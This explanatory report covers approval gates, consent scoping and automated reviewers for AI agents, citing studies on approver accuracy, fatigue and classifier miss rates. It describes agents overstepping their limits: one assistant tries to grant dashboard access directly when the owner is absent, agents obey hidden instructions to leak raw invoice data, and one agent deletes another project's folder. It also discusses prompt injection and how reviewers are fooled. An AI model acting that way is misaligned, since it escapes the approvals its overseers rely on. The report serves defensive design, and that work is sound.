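An agent shouldn't approve a payment it proposed, because whatever led it to propose a wrong one, such as an error or a hidden instruction, is likely to lead it to approve that payment too. *OpenPort Protocol* (2026), a specification for agents' access to tools, requires that an agent's credentials not be enough to approve high-risk changes. People approve those changes through a separate administrative service.

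Alice, by contrast, knows what she asked for and can spot a wrong amount. But she may share the misunderstanding that led to the payment, or she may be stealing. Her confirmation is a useful check on the agent, but the approver's decision is a check on both her and the agent.

For the most dangerous actions, an organisation can require two authorised people to approve a command before the system runs it. NIST calls this dual authorisation or two-person control. If an agent prepares a deletion and one engineer approves it, only one person has taken part, so two-person control still requires a second engineer. Amazon left it similarly unclear who counts when it required peer review after the Cost Explorer outage without defining a peer.

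Requiring two approvers mainly guards against dishonesty. The Missouri Office of Administration argues in *CC Separation of Duties* that malicious collusion between authorised people is much less likely than misconduct by one person. Suppose one employee in 500 would approve a fraudulent payment. If dishonesty were independent, both approvers would do so in one randomly chosen pair out of 250,000. But colleagues can recruit each other, so NIST suggests rotating the duty. A second approval does less to prevent honest mistakes if both people read the same misleading description.

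If a small organisation has too few people to separate the roles, Missouri's standard calls for compensating controls, such as more auditing. Under the control reproduced in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5*, people who administer access should not also run the audit function, so somebody else should do the auditing.

### An approval step by step

Tsipursky, in *An AI agent’s biometric approval needs an expiration clock*, imagines an agent that wants to buy replacement machinery for a company. A careful approval of that order would have eight steps:

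1. Hold. The agent submits the order, and the gate saves a complete copy, including the supplier, quantity, price and delivery address. In *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), the agent receives a reference for the pending approval and can get on with other work.
2. Route. The gate notifies the purchasing manager through a channel that the agent doesn't control. IBM describes a system, built with the security companies Yubico and Auth0, that sends the transaction details directly to the authorised person.
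3. Display. The manager sees the exact order. Gervais, in *What proof of human presence must mean*, argues that the screen should take these details from the same structured description that the purchasing system will enforce. The agent can add its reasons but can't replace the facts with its own summary.
4. Authenticate. The manager proves their identity with something the agent cannot produce, such as a touch on a hardware security key.
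5. Bind. The manager's device signs the decision together with a hash of the order, a short fingerprint that changes if any detail changes.
6. Check. Just before acting, the purchasing system confirms that the order still matches the fingerprint, that the approval hasn't expired and that nobody has used it already.
7. Execute. A separate service places the order from the saved copy and marks the approval as used.
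8. Log. The system records the agent, the approver, the version of the order on the screen, the decision and the result.

In Tsipursky's example, the agent finds a revised spreadsheet two minutes after the approval. The spreadsheet increases the quantity and changes the delivery address, so the fingerprint no longer matches and the manager has to decide again. European payment rules already work this way for many online payments. The authentication code must be specific to the amount and the payee, and changing either invalidates it.

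One time limit sets how long the request can wait for an answer, and another sets how long an approval remains valid. The order might wait until the end of the day, while the approval might last five minutes. If the manager doesn't answer, *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* lets the organisation either cancel the request or keep holding it. If the manager refuses, the system in *Agent-First Tool API* returns the reason to the agent, which can explain it to the user. A revised order would be a new request.

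*SUDP* (2026) makes the seventh step stricter by giving the secret, such as a payment key, to a separate custodian. The custodian uses the key only for the operation that an authoriser has signed, so the agent can trigger one payment but never holds a credential for making others. The authoriser is usually a person but can be another agent with delegated authority, so an organisation that wants a human decision has to require one explicitly.

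### Proof that a person approved

A successful face scan does not by itself show that a person approved an action. Gervais distinguishes three claims that each need their own evidence: the system recognised the expected person, a living person took part at that moment, and that person decided to allow this action. A replayed recording could support only the first claim. A face scan made during ordinary phone use could support the first two but not the third.

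WebAuthn, the web standard behind passkeys, distinguishes between a touch, which shows that somebody was there, and a PIN or fingerprint check, which verifies the user. Neither shows what the user agreed to. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) extends the standard to agents and adds a record of what the user agreed to. An approver first signs a mandate, which lists the services and actions open to the agent, the actions that still need fresh approval, and an expiry. Each later request from the agent carries two flags. The first is set if the action is within the mandate, and the second if a human approved that specific action. When the second flag is set, the request must also include the approver's own signature over a hash of the request.

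If a log uses the same marker for approval of a specific action and for a standing mandate, an action could appear as human-approved when the agent was relying on a mandate from three weeks earlier. Both can be legitimate, but an investigator needs to know which one the agent used.

TechRadar's *Why human-in-the-loop authorization is essential for securing AI agents*, by a product manager at Yubico, recommends hardware keys for high-risk approvals because criminals can intercept approvals sent to phones. Yubico sells such keys, but the advice is still sound when an agent runs on the approver's own computer. An agent that controls the browser could press an on-screen button, but it couldn't physically touch a key. The fallback method needs equal protection, because the key adds very little if an approver whose key fails can type "yes" into the agent's chat window.

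Approval mechanisms can be manipulated, and even a sound one can't prove that the approver understood the request, acted freely or decided wisely.

### A request for access to a dashboard

Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority* describes a test of a company assistant that could file requests for access. A tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was out and the deadline was the next day. Within seconds, the assistant skipped the request and tried to change the permissions directly, although nobody had told it to.

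The article then follows a hypothetical employee, Emily, who asks an assistant for view access to a dashboard about a customer called Acme. The system takes her identity from her sign-in and checks that she works on the Acme account. Emily then makes the first of the two human decisions her request needs by confirming what the agent will submit. When she confirms, the system records the agent, her account, the dashboard and the one permitted action, submitting a single request for view access. For a routine request like this, her signed-in session may be enough proof. The agent would need a new confirmation to request a different dashboard or a higher level of access.

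The request system accepts the submission once and returns a tracking number. If the reply gets lost, the agent can send the identical request again and receive the original number. A single-use confirmation therefore has to allow repeated messages, as long as they take effect only once. If it allowed only one message, a network fault could waste a valid confirmation.

The dashboard's owner makes the second decision. While the request is waiting, Emily says the owner is out and asks the agent to just give her access. The agent tries, but the application rejects the attempt because the agent's connection can only check permissions. A separate provisioning service holds the credential for changing them. The attempt goes into a log that the agent can't edit. If the company has named a backup approver, the agent offers Emily that option.

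Once the owner or the backup approves the request, the provisioning service reads the details from the stored request and ignores anything the agent says. It checks that the approver still has authority over the dashboard and that Emily is still eligible. If she has moved off the Acme account, the request goes to review. After making the change, the system must also check that Emily can open the dashboard, since a missing licence could block her.

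The article recommends testing the design with three runs:

- The approver agrees, and Emily's account should then be able to open the dashboard.
- The agent has the same user and the same deadline but tries to grant access directly. The application should refuse, and Emily's permissions should stay as they were.
- The reply gets lost after the system has saved the request. A retry should leave exactly one request.

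Emily signs in successfully in all three, so an application that treated her sign-in as sufficient authority would fail the second run.

### How far one approval reaches

Emily's confirmation covers one request. Many agent products also offer approvals that last for a session or indefinitely. Approving each action separately is safest, but it becomes tedious when the agent repeats harmless work. A session approval lasts until the session ends, and the task may have changed several times by then. "Always allow" is a form of standing access because it lasts until someone withdraws it.

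An approval can also cover too much. Suppose a user lets an agent search a sales folder for prices and chooses "always allow" for the search tool. The tool can also search the user's whole home directory, so the agent can later do that without asking.

Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026), in *Options, Not Clicks*, propose a system called ConLeash that reuses consent only within stated bounds. It describes each call by where the data comes from (*i*), where it goes (*o*), whether it is sensitive (*t*) and what the call does, such as read, write or delete (*E*). An earlier approval, with values marked by primes, covers a new call if

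*i* ⊑ *i*′, *o* ⊑ *o*′, *t* ⊆ *t*′ and *E* ⊆ *E*′

The symbol ⊑ means "is no wider than". For example, a file is no wider than its folder. All four conditions must hold, so permission to read a folder doesn't allow the agent to delete anything in it.

In the example below, the user has also set an absolute rule that the agent must never send files from outside the project to external recipients.

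| The agent's call | What ConLeash does |
|---|---|
| Search the sales folder for prices | Asks, and the user allows reading anywhere in that folder |
| Search the same folder again | Lets the call through |
| Search the home directory | Asks again, because the location is wider, and the user agrees |
| Compress a sensitive file from the home directory and email it to an outsider | Blocks the email without asking |

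The last call fails because ConLeash carries the "sensitive" label over to the compressed copy of the file. No later approval can override the absolute rule.

Li and colleagues tested ConLeash on 984 sequences of tool calls that a language model generated and the researchers reviewed. ConLeash let through 98.3% of harmless calls and flagged all 1,440 calls that went beyond an earlier approval. It also caught 341 of the 356 calls that broke an absolute rule. Most of the misses involved rules it couldn't express, such as never inviting outsiders to a calendar event. The researchers worked out the correct answers by simulating the same consent process, so these scores mainly show that the software applies its own definition consistently.

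They also replayed 50 real sessions from six developers at two companies. ConLeash caught 278 of 291 boundary crossings, or 95.5%. Permanent approval for each tool caught none, as expected, and Claude Code's auto mode caught six. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with auto mode is unfair, because auto mode checks for actions that are risky in themselves and doesn't track what the user has agreed to. The gap still matters in practice. In one session, an agent that had permission to work on one project deleted a folder belonging to another, and auto mode approved this as an ordinary local file operation.

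In a study with 16 people, participants chose "always allow" for 46.3% of their decisions with ConLeash and 13.3% with ordinary prompts. ConLeash's permanent approvals had boundaries, and a call outside them brought a new prompt, so the higher rate is less worrying than it would normally be. ConLeash allowed 41.9% of calls based on earlier consent, and 15 of the 16 participants preferred it. The study was small, and people can still choose a boundary that is too wide.

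ConLeash takes 8.2 milliseconds to make a decision, but a language model first has to classify the call, which takes another 4.69 seconds unless the system has prepared the answer in advance. A wrong classification can lead to a missed prompt. ConLeash also can't express a time limit such as "allow for today", so an organisation that wants these approvals to expire has to add that separately.

### Deputies, successors and emergencies

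An approver will sometimes be asleep or on holiday, so each kind of action needs a named deputy, as well as someone who can undo a wrong decision. Suppose the approver and the deputy are each able to answer within an hour 80% of the time. If either may decide, the chance that someone answers in time is

1 − (0.2 × 0.2) = 96%

If the action needs approval from both people, the chance that both are available is only 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. With a third qualified person, and approval from any two of the three, the chance rises to about 90%. These figures assume that absences are independent, which is wrong on a public holiday because many people are away at once.

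A deputy needs their own account and credentials. If the approver lends them a security key, the log will show the approver's name instead of the deputy's. PromptQL recommends letting a manager reassign a request. The agent and the person who started the task should not influence the reassignment, because they could pick whoever refuses least often.

The company's records should identify an approver by both name and post, for example "M. Okafor, head of IT security", just as they should for the person accountable for a workflow. If the record gives only the post, a new head of IT security may not know about the duty. At the handover, the company puts the successor's name in the record, removes Okafor's power to approve and reassigns any waiting requests. The successor should also review every "always allow" permission that Okafor granted.

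In an emergency, waiting for approval may do more harm than acting without it. NIST tells organisations to consider this risk before they require two approvals for actions that protect public safety or the environment. Its catalogue also describes emergency accounts, which may bypass normal authorisation. The system should remove or disable these accounts automatically after a set time.

Only a person should be able to declare an emergency, because an agent that could do so would in effect approve its own requests. Suppose an attacker is using a stolen account at 3 a.m. and neither Okafor nor the deputy answers. The engineer on call could open emergency access for one hour, limited to disabling that account. Okafor would review this in the morning and confirm or reverse it. Emergency access shouldn't allow messages to be permanently deleted, because Okafor couldn't restore them the next day.

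Later review also requires a complete record. In the TechRadar article on "I approve", an executive at the network company Extreme Networks imagines an agent that repairs a network fault at 4 a.m. and makes three other changes, all broader than intended. Its constraints didn't require it to flag the decisions behind those changes, so the person who reads the logs in the morning assumes the problem is solved.

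### Bottlenecks and scapegoats

Waiting for particular people can make an agent's work slower and more expensive. The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, an opinion piece by an executive at the database company MongoDB, cites a McKinsey finding about a bank's customer-service agent. Human oversight accounted for 70% to 75% of the agent's variable running costs, compared with 20% to 25% for the language model. The finding covers human oversight in general for one kind of agent, so it doesn't show how much naming an approver adds to the cost.

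The number of requests probably matters more than whether the approver is named. If 200 agents each send four requests a day and each request takes three minutes, the company needs 40 hours of approval time a day, or five full-time people, whether or not they are named. The company can reduce that time by requiring approval only for serious actions. Joint guidance in the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) keeps human approval for high-impact actions, according to Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance*. The company can then divide the remaining requests by subject, with a different approver for each. Fewer requests also make each decision more meaningful. NIST's *Back to the Future* warns that people who get used to clicking "allow" undermine the accountability that approval was meant to provide.

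Naming an approver can also give an organisation someone to blame. Suppose Okafor receives 60 requests a shift, each with a one-line summary, and colleagues complain whenever an agent has to wait. One approval locks the finance team out on payday. The only signature in the log is Okafor's, although the people who designed the approval screen and set the workload may have done more to cause the mistake.

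Removing Okafor's name would make it harder to find out what happened, without reducing the workload. A better remedy is to hold approvers responsible only for what they could reasonably have judged. The log helps if it includes the request as it appeared on screen. If the request didn't show that the account belonged to the whole finance team, the fault lies largely with whoever designed it. Tsipursky recommends giving approvers a visible way to refuse, ask a question or pass the decision to someone with different authority. They also need enough time, and they must be able to refuse without being punished for the delay. The person accountable for the workflow should answer for those conditions. If the company can't provide them, it should move the action down to level 1, so that a person has to carry it out.

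## How well people and automated reviewers judge requests

An approval gate protects an organisation only if the approver refuses the requests that should be refused. Users of coding agents rarely refuse requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, reported that users accept 93% of permission prompts. By August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97%.

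These approval rates alone show little about how well people judge requests. If 97 of every 100 requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 97%, but a reviewer who refused three at random would also approve 97% and would let nearly every dangerous request through. To measure how well people judge, researchers need to know which requests are dangerous, so they usually plant some.

### What the approver can see

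Suppose a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. A vendor's note contains hidden instructions, and the agent follows them and copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. It then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The tool is permitted, the auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is ordinary. An approver can spot the problem only if they know what the user asked for and what the agent put in the file several steps earlier.

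Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested whether a better screen helps people catch requests that break a user's restrictions. They assigned 80 unpaid volunteers to four screens, 20 to each. Each volunteer judged six legitimate requests and six that broke the restrictions, making 960 decisions in total across the study.

The first screen, an ordinary prompt, briefly described the action. The second added exact details, such as the file and the recipient. The third also showed the user's original instructions and a full log in time order. The fourth, called the Cumulative Consent Ledger, had the same facts as the log but combined the relevant ones into a statement of what the action would do. In the invoice case, the approver read that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. The approver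 still had to compare this with the user's instruction, which appeared at the top of the screen.

| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Consent Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

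Most of the improvement came from giving people more information, and the benefit of rearranging it is uncertain. After adjusting for differences between people and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimated that the Ledger reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log. The plausible range runs from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase, so the true effect may be zero. People took about five seconds less with the Ledger than with the log, but twice as long as with the ordinary prompt.

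People also refused more legitimate requests as the screens became fuller, so some of the drop in unsafe approvals may reflect general suspicion. But between the first screen and the last, unsafe approvals fell by 31 points and legitimate ones by only 6, so people had mostly become better at telling the two kinds of request apart.

The Ledger showed no advantage over the log when a violation depended on a chain of steps. People approved 7 of 30 such requests with each. A single sentence may be too short to explain how data passed through several files.

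Even the 24.2% is probably optimistic for ordinary work, because half of the requests in the experiment were malicious and participants had good reason to be suspicious. An office approver might see one bad request in several hundred.

The statements on the Ledger screen were also correct, but a working system would have to produce them with monitoring software. In a separate test, the researchers' software detected 107 of 120 violations and raised false alarms on 5 of 120 harmless requests. An approver who trusts the summary could easily miss the 13 undetected violations, and the researchers have not yet tested how people respond to an incorrect summary.

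The researchers also let the software block actions without asking anyone. For one agent, this cut the number of malicious runs that ended in an unsafe action from 52 of 120 to 6, while completed legitimate tasks fell from 104 to 100. People did worse with every screen, although they were tested on different cases. The result also depended on complete records. When some were missing and the software blocked every action it couldn't trace, the agent completed only 76.7% of legitimate tasks.

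### When people write the rules

Setting rules in advance could spare people these decisions, but the people who did so in Yan's experiment blocked less over-reach. All 113 participants supervised a simulated assistant through the same 18 actions, set over one day. The task required 11 of them, and the other seven were over-reach, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

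One group of participants judged every action. In the second group, an automated reviewer let some actions through and sent the rest to the participant. In the third, participants' own standing rules determined which actions the system allowed, blocked or referred back to them.

| | Judged every action | Automated review first | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Over-reach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
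| Over-reach approved when the participant was asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Prompts per participant | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

In the third group, 148 over-reach actions went ahead. Participants approved 133 of them at a prompt, and only 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. Most of the rules (114 of 140) were "ask" rules, which left the decision to a later prompt.

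The broad categories explain only part of this. Every action in the private-information category was over-reach, so "never" would have blocked no legitimate action there, yet 23 of 35 participants chose "ask". They could not have known which requests would come that day, and "ask" let them decide later. As the middle option between "allow" and "never", "ask" is only as cautious as the person who later answers the prompt.

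The experiment can't show why the people who wrote rules then approved more over-reach. They may have felt that their rules already protected them. Selection also contributed, because participants who chose "never" for a category received no prompts about it, so more permissive participants answered those prompts. Selection can't explain the lower overall blocking rate, though, because that rate includes everything the "never" rules blocked. People in all three groups felt similarly in control.

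In the automated-review group, the reviewing model sent all seven over-reach actions to the participants, so a person approved every one that got through. Reducing the number of prompts from 18 to 10 did not visibly improve people's judgement.

Not every approval was a mistake, however. Yan counted anything outside the assigned task as over-reach, and some participants may have welcomed the extra help. Of the 34 people who judged every action, 30 approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight, but only 7 approved a public post announcing that the user was travelling. After a correction for multiple comparisons, the gap between the rules group and the automated-review group was no longer statistically reliable, but the gap between the rules group and the people who judged every action remained reliable.

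### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from answering too many requests. Eighteen prompts are too few to cause it, but a coding agent can produce hundreds in a working day.

Anthropic measured how often people refuse dangerous commands by having 1,053 paid testers do coding tasks in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, the research vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it would not run anything dangerous. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

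Fatigue accounts for the fall in refusals from 17% to 5%, but 83% of testers approved the command even early on. The code was not theirs and they had nothing at stake, so developers protecting their own systems would probably do better. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing manual prompts with its own automated reviewer. Hossain's volunteers refused 45% of unsafe requests with an equally bare prompt, but reviewing requests was their only task and half of the requests were unsafe.

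People also turn prompts off when there are too many. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files, from February 2024 to March 2026. Some described losses, and others described attacks or weaknesses that could lead to them. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the reports. In 80 of these, the user had allowed actions to run without prompts. In 31, the prompt did not give the user enough information to judge the request. A few involved both problems. One Cursor user turned off delete protection so that an agent could clear up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

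Such a collection shows that even an attentive user can approve a harmful action when the prompt is uninformative. A request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains. The collection can't show how often approval fails, because nobody files a public report when a prompt works.

Practitioners report similar habits. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 people who use agents at work and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 survey respondents who answered the questions on permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default (respondents could select more than one habit). A third said they had become less careful over time, which is probably an underestimate because people may not notice or admit it. One interviewee complained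 that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of working faster.

In the same survey, 76.6% also said they check requests more carefully when they involve writing, deleting or gaining privileges. This is sensible when the risk is clear from the request, but it offers little protection against a harmful script with an innocent name.

Developers who carefully review an agent's code don't necessarily review its actions carefully. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one of seven kinds of agent action without close review. The figure was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote and 67% among the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. Developers can catch bad code later, but a command that leaks a password may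 leave no trace in the code.

Among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Awareness probably doesn't make people careless, since developers who give agents more ambitious work may both hear of more incidents and approve more requests. But the finding gives organisations little reason to expect a training course on agent incidents to solve the problem.

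### How automated reviewers work and fail

An automated reviewer doesn't get tired. The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't get an action approved by giving a plausible excuse. The classifier also doesn't receive the contents of files or web pages, where an attacker might have hidden instructions.

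The classifier has two stages: the first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking, and the second reasons more carefully about whatever the first flagged. Anthropic tested it on 10,000 ordinary actions by its staff's agents and on 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted. The first stage alone wrongly flagged 8.5% of the ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of the over-reaching ones. Adding the second stage cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised the miss rate to 17%. With only 52 cases, the true two-stage miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

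If 10 of every 10,000 actions are dangerous, a classifier with these error rates would stop about eight of them and also block about 40 harmless actions. The false alarms matter less than they would with a human approver, because the agent receives the refusal and can usually find another way to do the work.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. For example, a user might say "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed set of code changes), and the agent then tries to overwrite the branch's shared history. The classifier may treat the user's remark as permission, although the user never agreed to overwrite the history.

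In the August study, the classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands that the testers had seen, or 89%, and did equally well in long and short sessions. Anthropic also reports that none of 720 prompt-injection attempts succeeded with auto mode on. But only 0.09% succeeded against its latest models with permission checks bypassed, so nearly all of that protection came from the models. The controls made a substantial difference for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, against which 19.03% of the attacks succeeded with full access and 5.83% in Auto-review mode.

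Such figures depend heavily on the choice of test cases. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 128 requests in which the user's aim was clear but the exact target, extent or risk was not. Tu and Tu report that the classifier missed as many as 81% of the over-reaching actions in this test. This was partly because 36.8% of the actions never reached it. Auto mode lets an agent edit files in the project folder without a check, and an edit can sometimes have the same effect as a command that the classifier would block. Anthropic has since revised the classifier, so 81% is not its current miss rate. But users do give vague instructions, and a reviewer that relies on the user's words to establish consent will struggle with them.

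OpenAI's reviewer has a narrower job because it judges only actions that would leave the agent's sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stay inside the sandbox. The reviewer receives the other 720 and approves 713. The agent finds a safer route after four of the seven refusals and asks the user after the other three, so the user gets three prompts instead of the 720 they would have had without the reviewer.

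In OpenAI's own use, the reviewer approved 99.1% of the requests it received. That figure is as hard to interpret as the users' 97%, but OpenAI also tested the reviewer on invented cases of over-reach, and it refused 90.3% of them. Trębacz and colleagues warn that testers misled the reviewer into approving commands. The reviewer also can't catch harm that occurs entirely inside the sandbox.

### Judging effects instead of commands

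People and models can both misjudge a request when they see only its text, because the same command can do different things in different projects. For example, a developer might ask an agent to remove old build files and recompile a program, and the agent might propose `make clean && make`. A file in the project determines what `clean` deletes, so the command could remove temporary files in one project and the source code and its entire history in another.

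Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, built a system called Caper that tries the command before deciding:

1. It saves a snapshot of the isolated container in which the agent works.
2. It runs the command there with the network disconnected and withholds the output from the agent.
3. It produces a short report of files changed, secrets read and connections attempted.
4. A separate model compares the report with the user's request.
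5. If the model approves, Caper keeps the result. Otherwise it restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason.

In one recorded case, the agent ran a script called `check-deps.py`, which was supposed to check a project's dependencies. The report showed that the script had read a credentials file and tried to contact outside addresses, so the model blocked it.

Of 682 tasks that each contained a potential harm, 6.7% ended in harm with Caper, compared with 14.8% to 21.2% with six other systems. The researchers also wrote 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command started a tool that destroyed a protected file. With Caper, 7.8% of these ended in harm, compared with 35.3% to 94.1% with the other systems. Each task also had a harmless version with the same request and command but a safe tool, and Caper wrongly blocked 1.0% of these. Reviewers that relied on the text tended to treat both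 versions alike, because the text was the same.

Caper can undo only what happens inside the container. It can't send an email or make a payment as a trial, so a reviewer still has to judge those actions by their predicted effects. A statement like the one in the Consent Ledger is more useful for these actions because it shows the approver what data is about to leave.

Zhong and colleagues' file system holds an agent's changes until the user reviews them at the end, though it still prompts the user before the agent opens sensitive files. In 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight, and the system held the changes from the other three for the user to reject. Reviewing changes at the end replaces many small decisions with one large one, but in the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 55% of developers said that large changes or changes spread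 over many files were hard to review.

### Reviewer hours and second reviewers

Better information takes longer to read. Suppose a company's agents send one approver 200 requests a day. At the median times in the Ledger study, the ordinary prompt takes

200 × 16.3 seconds = 3,260 seconds, or about 54 minutes

and the Ledger takes

200 × 33.2 seconds = 6,640 seconds, or about 1 hour 51 minutes

The full log would take about 2 hours 9 minutes. These totals are probably too low, because a few difficult requests can take much longer than the median and the approver also loses time returning to other work.

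If two of the 200 requests are unsafe, then at the study's rates the approver would approve 1.1 of them a day with the ordinary prompt and about 0.5 with the Ledger. Using the Ledger would add nearly an hour of work each day and prevent about three unsafe approvals over a five-day week. The approver would also wrongly refuse 28 legitimate requests a day instead of 16 or 17. In practice, someone who rarely sees an unsafe request would probably refuse fewer requests, safe or unsafe, which would mean fewer false refusals but also less protection.

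A second approver might catch what the first one misses. If each approves an unsafe request with probability *p*, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that both approve it is *p*². That is about 5.9% with the Ledger (*p* = 0.242) and about 30% with the ordinary prompt (*p* = 0.55).

Mistakes are rarely independent. If ρ is the correlation between the two decisions, from 0 when they are unrelated to 1 when the approvers always agree, the chance becomes

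*p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*)

With the Ledger and a correlation of 0.5 between the two approvers, 15% of unsafe requests get past both. This rises to 24.2% with a correlation of 1, because the second approver then catches nothing that the first missed.

Reviewers working independently can make the same mistakes because some requests look acceptable to almost everyone. In Yan's study, people who judged every action approved 40.3% of the over-reaching ones. Nearly everyone approved the airport call, while few approved the public post. Averaged across the seven over-reaching actions, the chance that two such people would both approve is about 20%. It would be about 16% if all seven were equally likely to be approved.

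By Anthropic's counts, human testers approved 910 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, the classifier allowed 116, and both let through 110. If their mistakes had been independent, both would have let through about 100. Requiring both to approve would stop 800 of the commands the testers approved, but only six of those the classifier allowed. A second reviewer helps only by refusing requests the first would approve, and these testers refused too few requests of any kind to add much.

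An organisation can test its own approvers by occasionally planting a dangerous request, as Anthropic did, and setting the gate so that nothing runs if the request is approved. How often approvers refuse these requests is much better evidence of their judgment than their approval rate. Approvers who know that such tests happen also have another reason to read each request.

### A person in every decision or only in some

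Two American officials disagreed at a Washington conference on 21 October 2026 about whether a person must always be involved (MeriTalk, 2026). Ajay Phogat, senior adviser to the chief information officer at Customs and Border Protection, said that the human "has always to be in the loop". Rudolf Rojas, who leads security for an IT programme at the Agriculture Department, doubted that agencies could keep a person involved at every step, given cutbacks and limited contract support. Rojas wanted tools to do the work and report back, with restricted privileges and continuous monitoring.

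The two positions may be closer than they sound. Phogat did not say that a person must approve every tool call, and someone who sets an agent's limits and can stop it is also, in a sense, in the loop. Rojas was strict about access and would not give an agent an employee's own privileges. The remaining dispute is over which actions may go ahead before anyone has looked at them.

A person is worth involving throughout because a person, unlike a classifier, can answer for a decision and may know something that no system has recorded. Automated reviewers also repeat their mistakes wherever they run, so an attacker who finds wording that fools a classifier can use it against every organisation that runs the same version.

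But the evidence on fatigue suggests that requiring approval for everything would often produce only the appearance of oversight. People who find the rule intolerable get around it. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began with permission checks bypassed. OpenAI found a settings file that always allowed a command that started another copy of Codex with no approvals.

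The alternative, described in OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, is to let everyday low-risk actions proceed without friction and stop higher-risk ones for review. This depends on sorting the actions correctly, because nobody reviews a dangerous action that the system has classed as safe. It also relies on people judging well when they have fewer requests, but participants in Yan's automated-review group received only ten prompts, seven of them for over-reach, and still approved almost half of the over-reach. An organisation that reserves approval for rare cases therefore also has to show the approver what each action would do.

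Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of individual permission requests. Users often reject a plan because they want the work done differently, so the 39% isn't a measure of safety. But most users can understand a plan and have an opinion about it, which is a reason to have them make more of their decisions at the planning stage and leave routine commands to access limits and automated review.

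Rojas has the better case for large volumes of routine work, but Phogat's rule is still right for serious, irreversible actions, where a classifier that misses one in ten is not good enough. Anthropic recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production systems, even with auto mode on. An organisation with ten such actions a day could review them all in less than six minutes at the Ledger's pace, so it could spend several times as long on each.

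## Access rules in a software delivery pipeline

Software teams had procedures to control changes to production systems long before agents began writing code. A delivery pipeline is the series of steps that takes a change from a request to the system customers use. Its controls work for agents too, but several rely on each account belonging to one person.

A change usually starts as a ticket, which is a written request such as "customers can't update their phone numbers". The program's code and the history of every edit are in a repository. A developer or an agent edits the code on a branch, a separate line of work, and saves the edits as commits. They then open a pull request to merge the branch into the main one. An automated build turns the code into a running program and tests it. The team tries the result in staging and then releases it to production. Each stage has its own credentials:

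| Stage | Typical credential | What misuse could do |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket | An account in the ticketing system | Change what the agent sets out to do |
| Branch | A token for pushing code to the repository | Alter the program |
| Build | Access to code libraries and sometimes to the repository | Add something to the program after people have reviewed it |
| Staging | A login to the test system | Spoil the tests, or expose any real data copied there |
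| Release | A cloud role and a production database login | Change or delete what customers depend on |

Build credentials are easy to overlook because no person uses them. In 2025, a malicious prompt turned up in Amazon Q, an AI coding extension. AWS blamed "an inappropriately scoped GitHub token" in the project's build configuration, according to TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap*.

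NIST's *DevSecOps Practices* (2026), a draft guide to secure software delivery, asks for AI-assisted changes to get a level of review comparable to that for human changes. Many teams don't do this. In a SonarSource survey of 1,100 developers, cited by TechTarget, 96% did not trust AI-written code to work correctly, but only 48% always checked it before committing it. SonarSource sells a code-checking tool.

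### Protecting the main branch

Most teams release from the main branch, so they restrict who can change it. *About protected branches* describes the rules available on GitHub, the most widely used code hosting service. By default, protecting a branch stops people from deleting it or overwriting its history. A team can also require approving reviews, passing tests, and approval from a "code owner", a person responsible for particular files.

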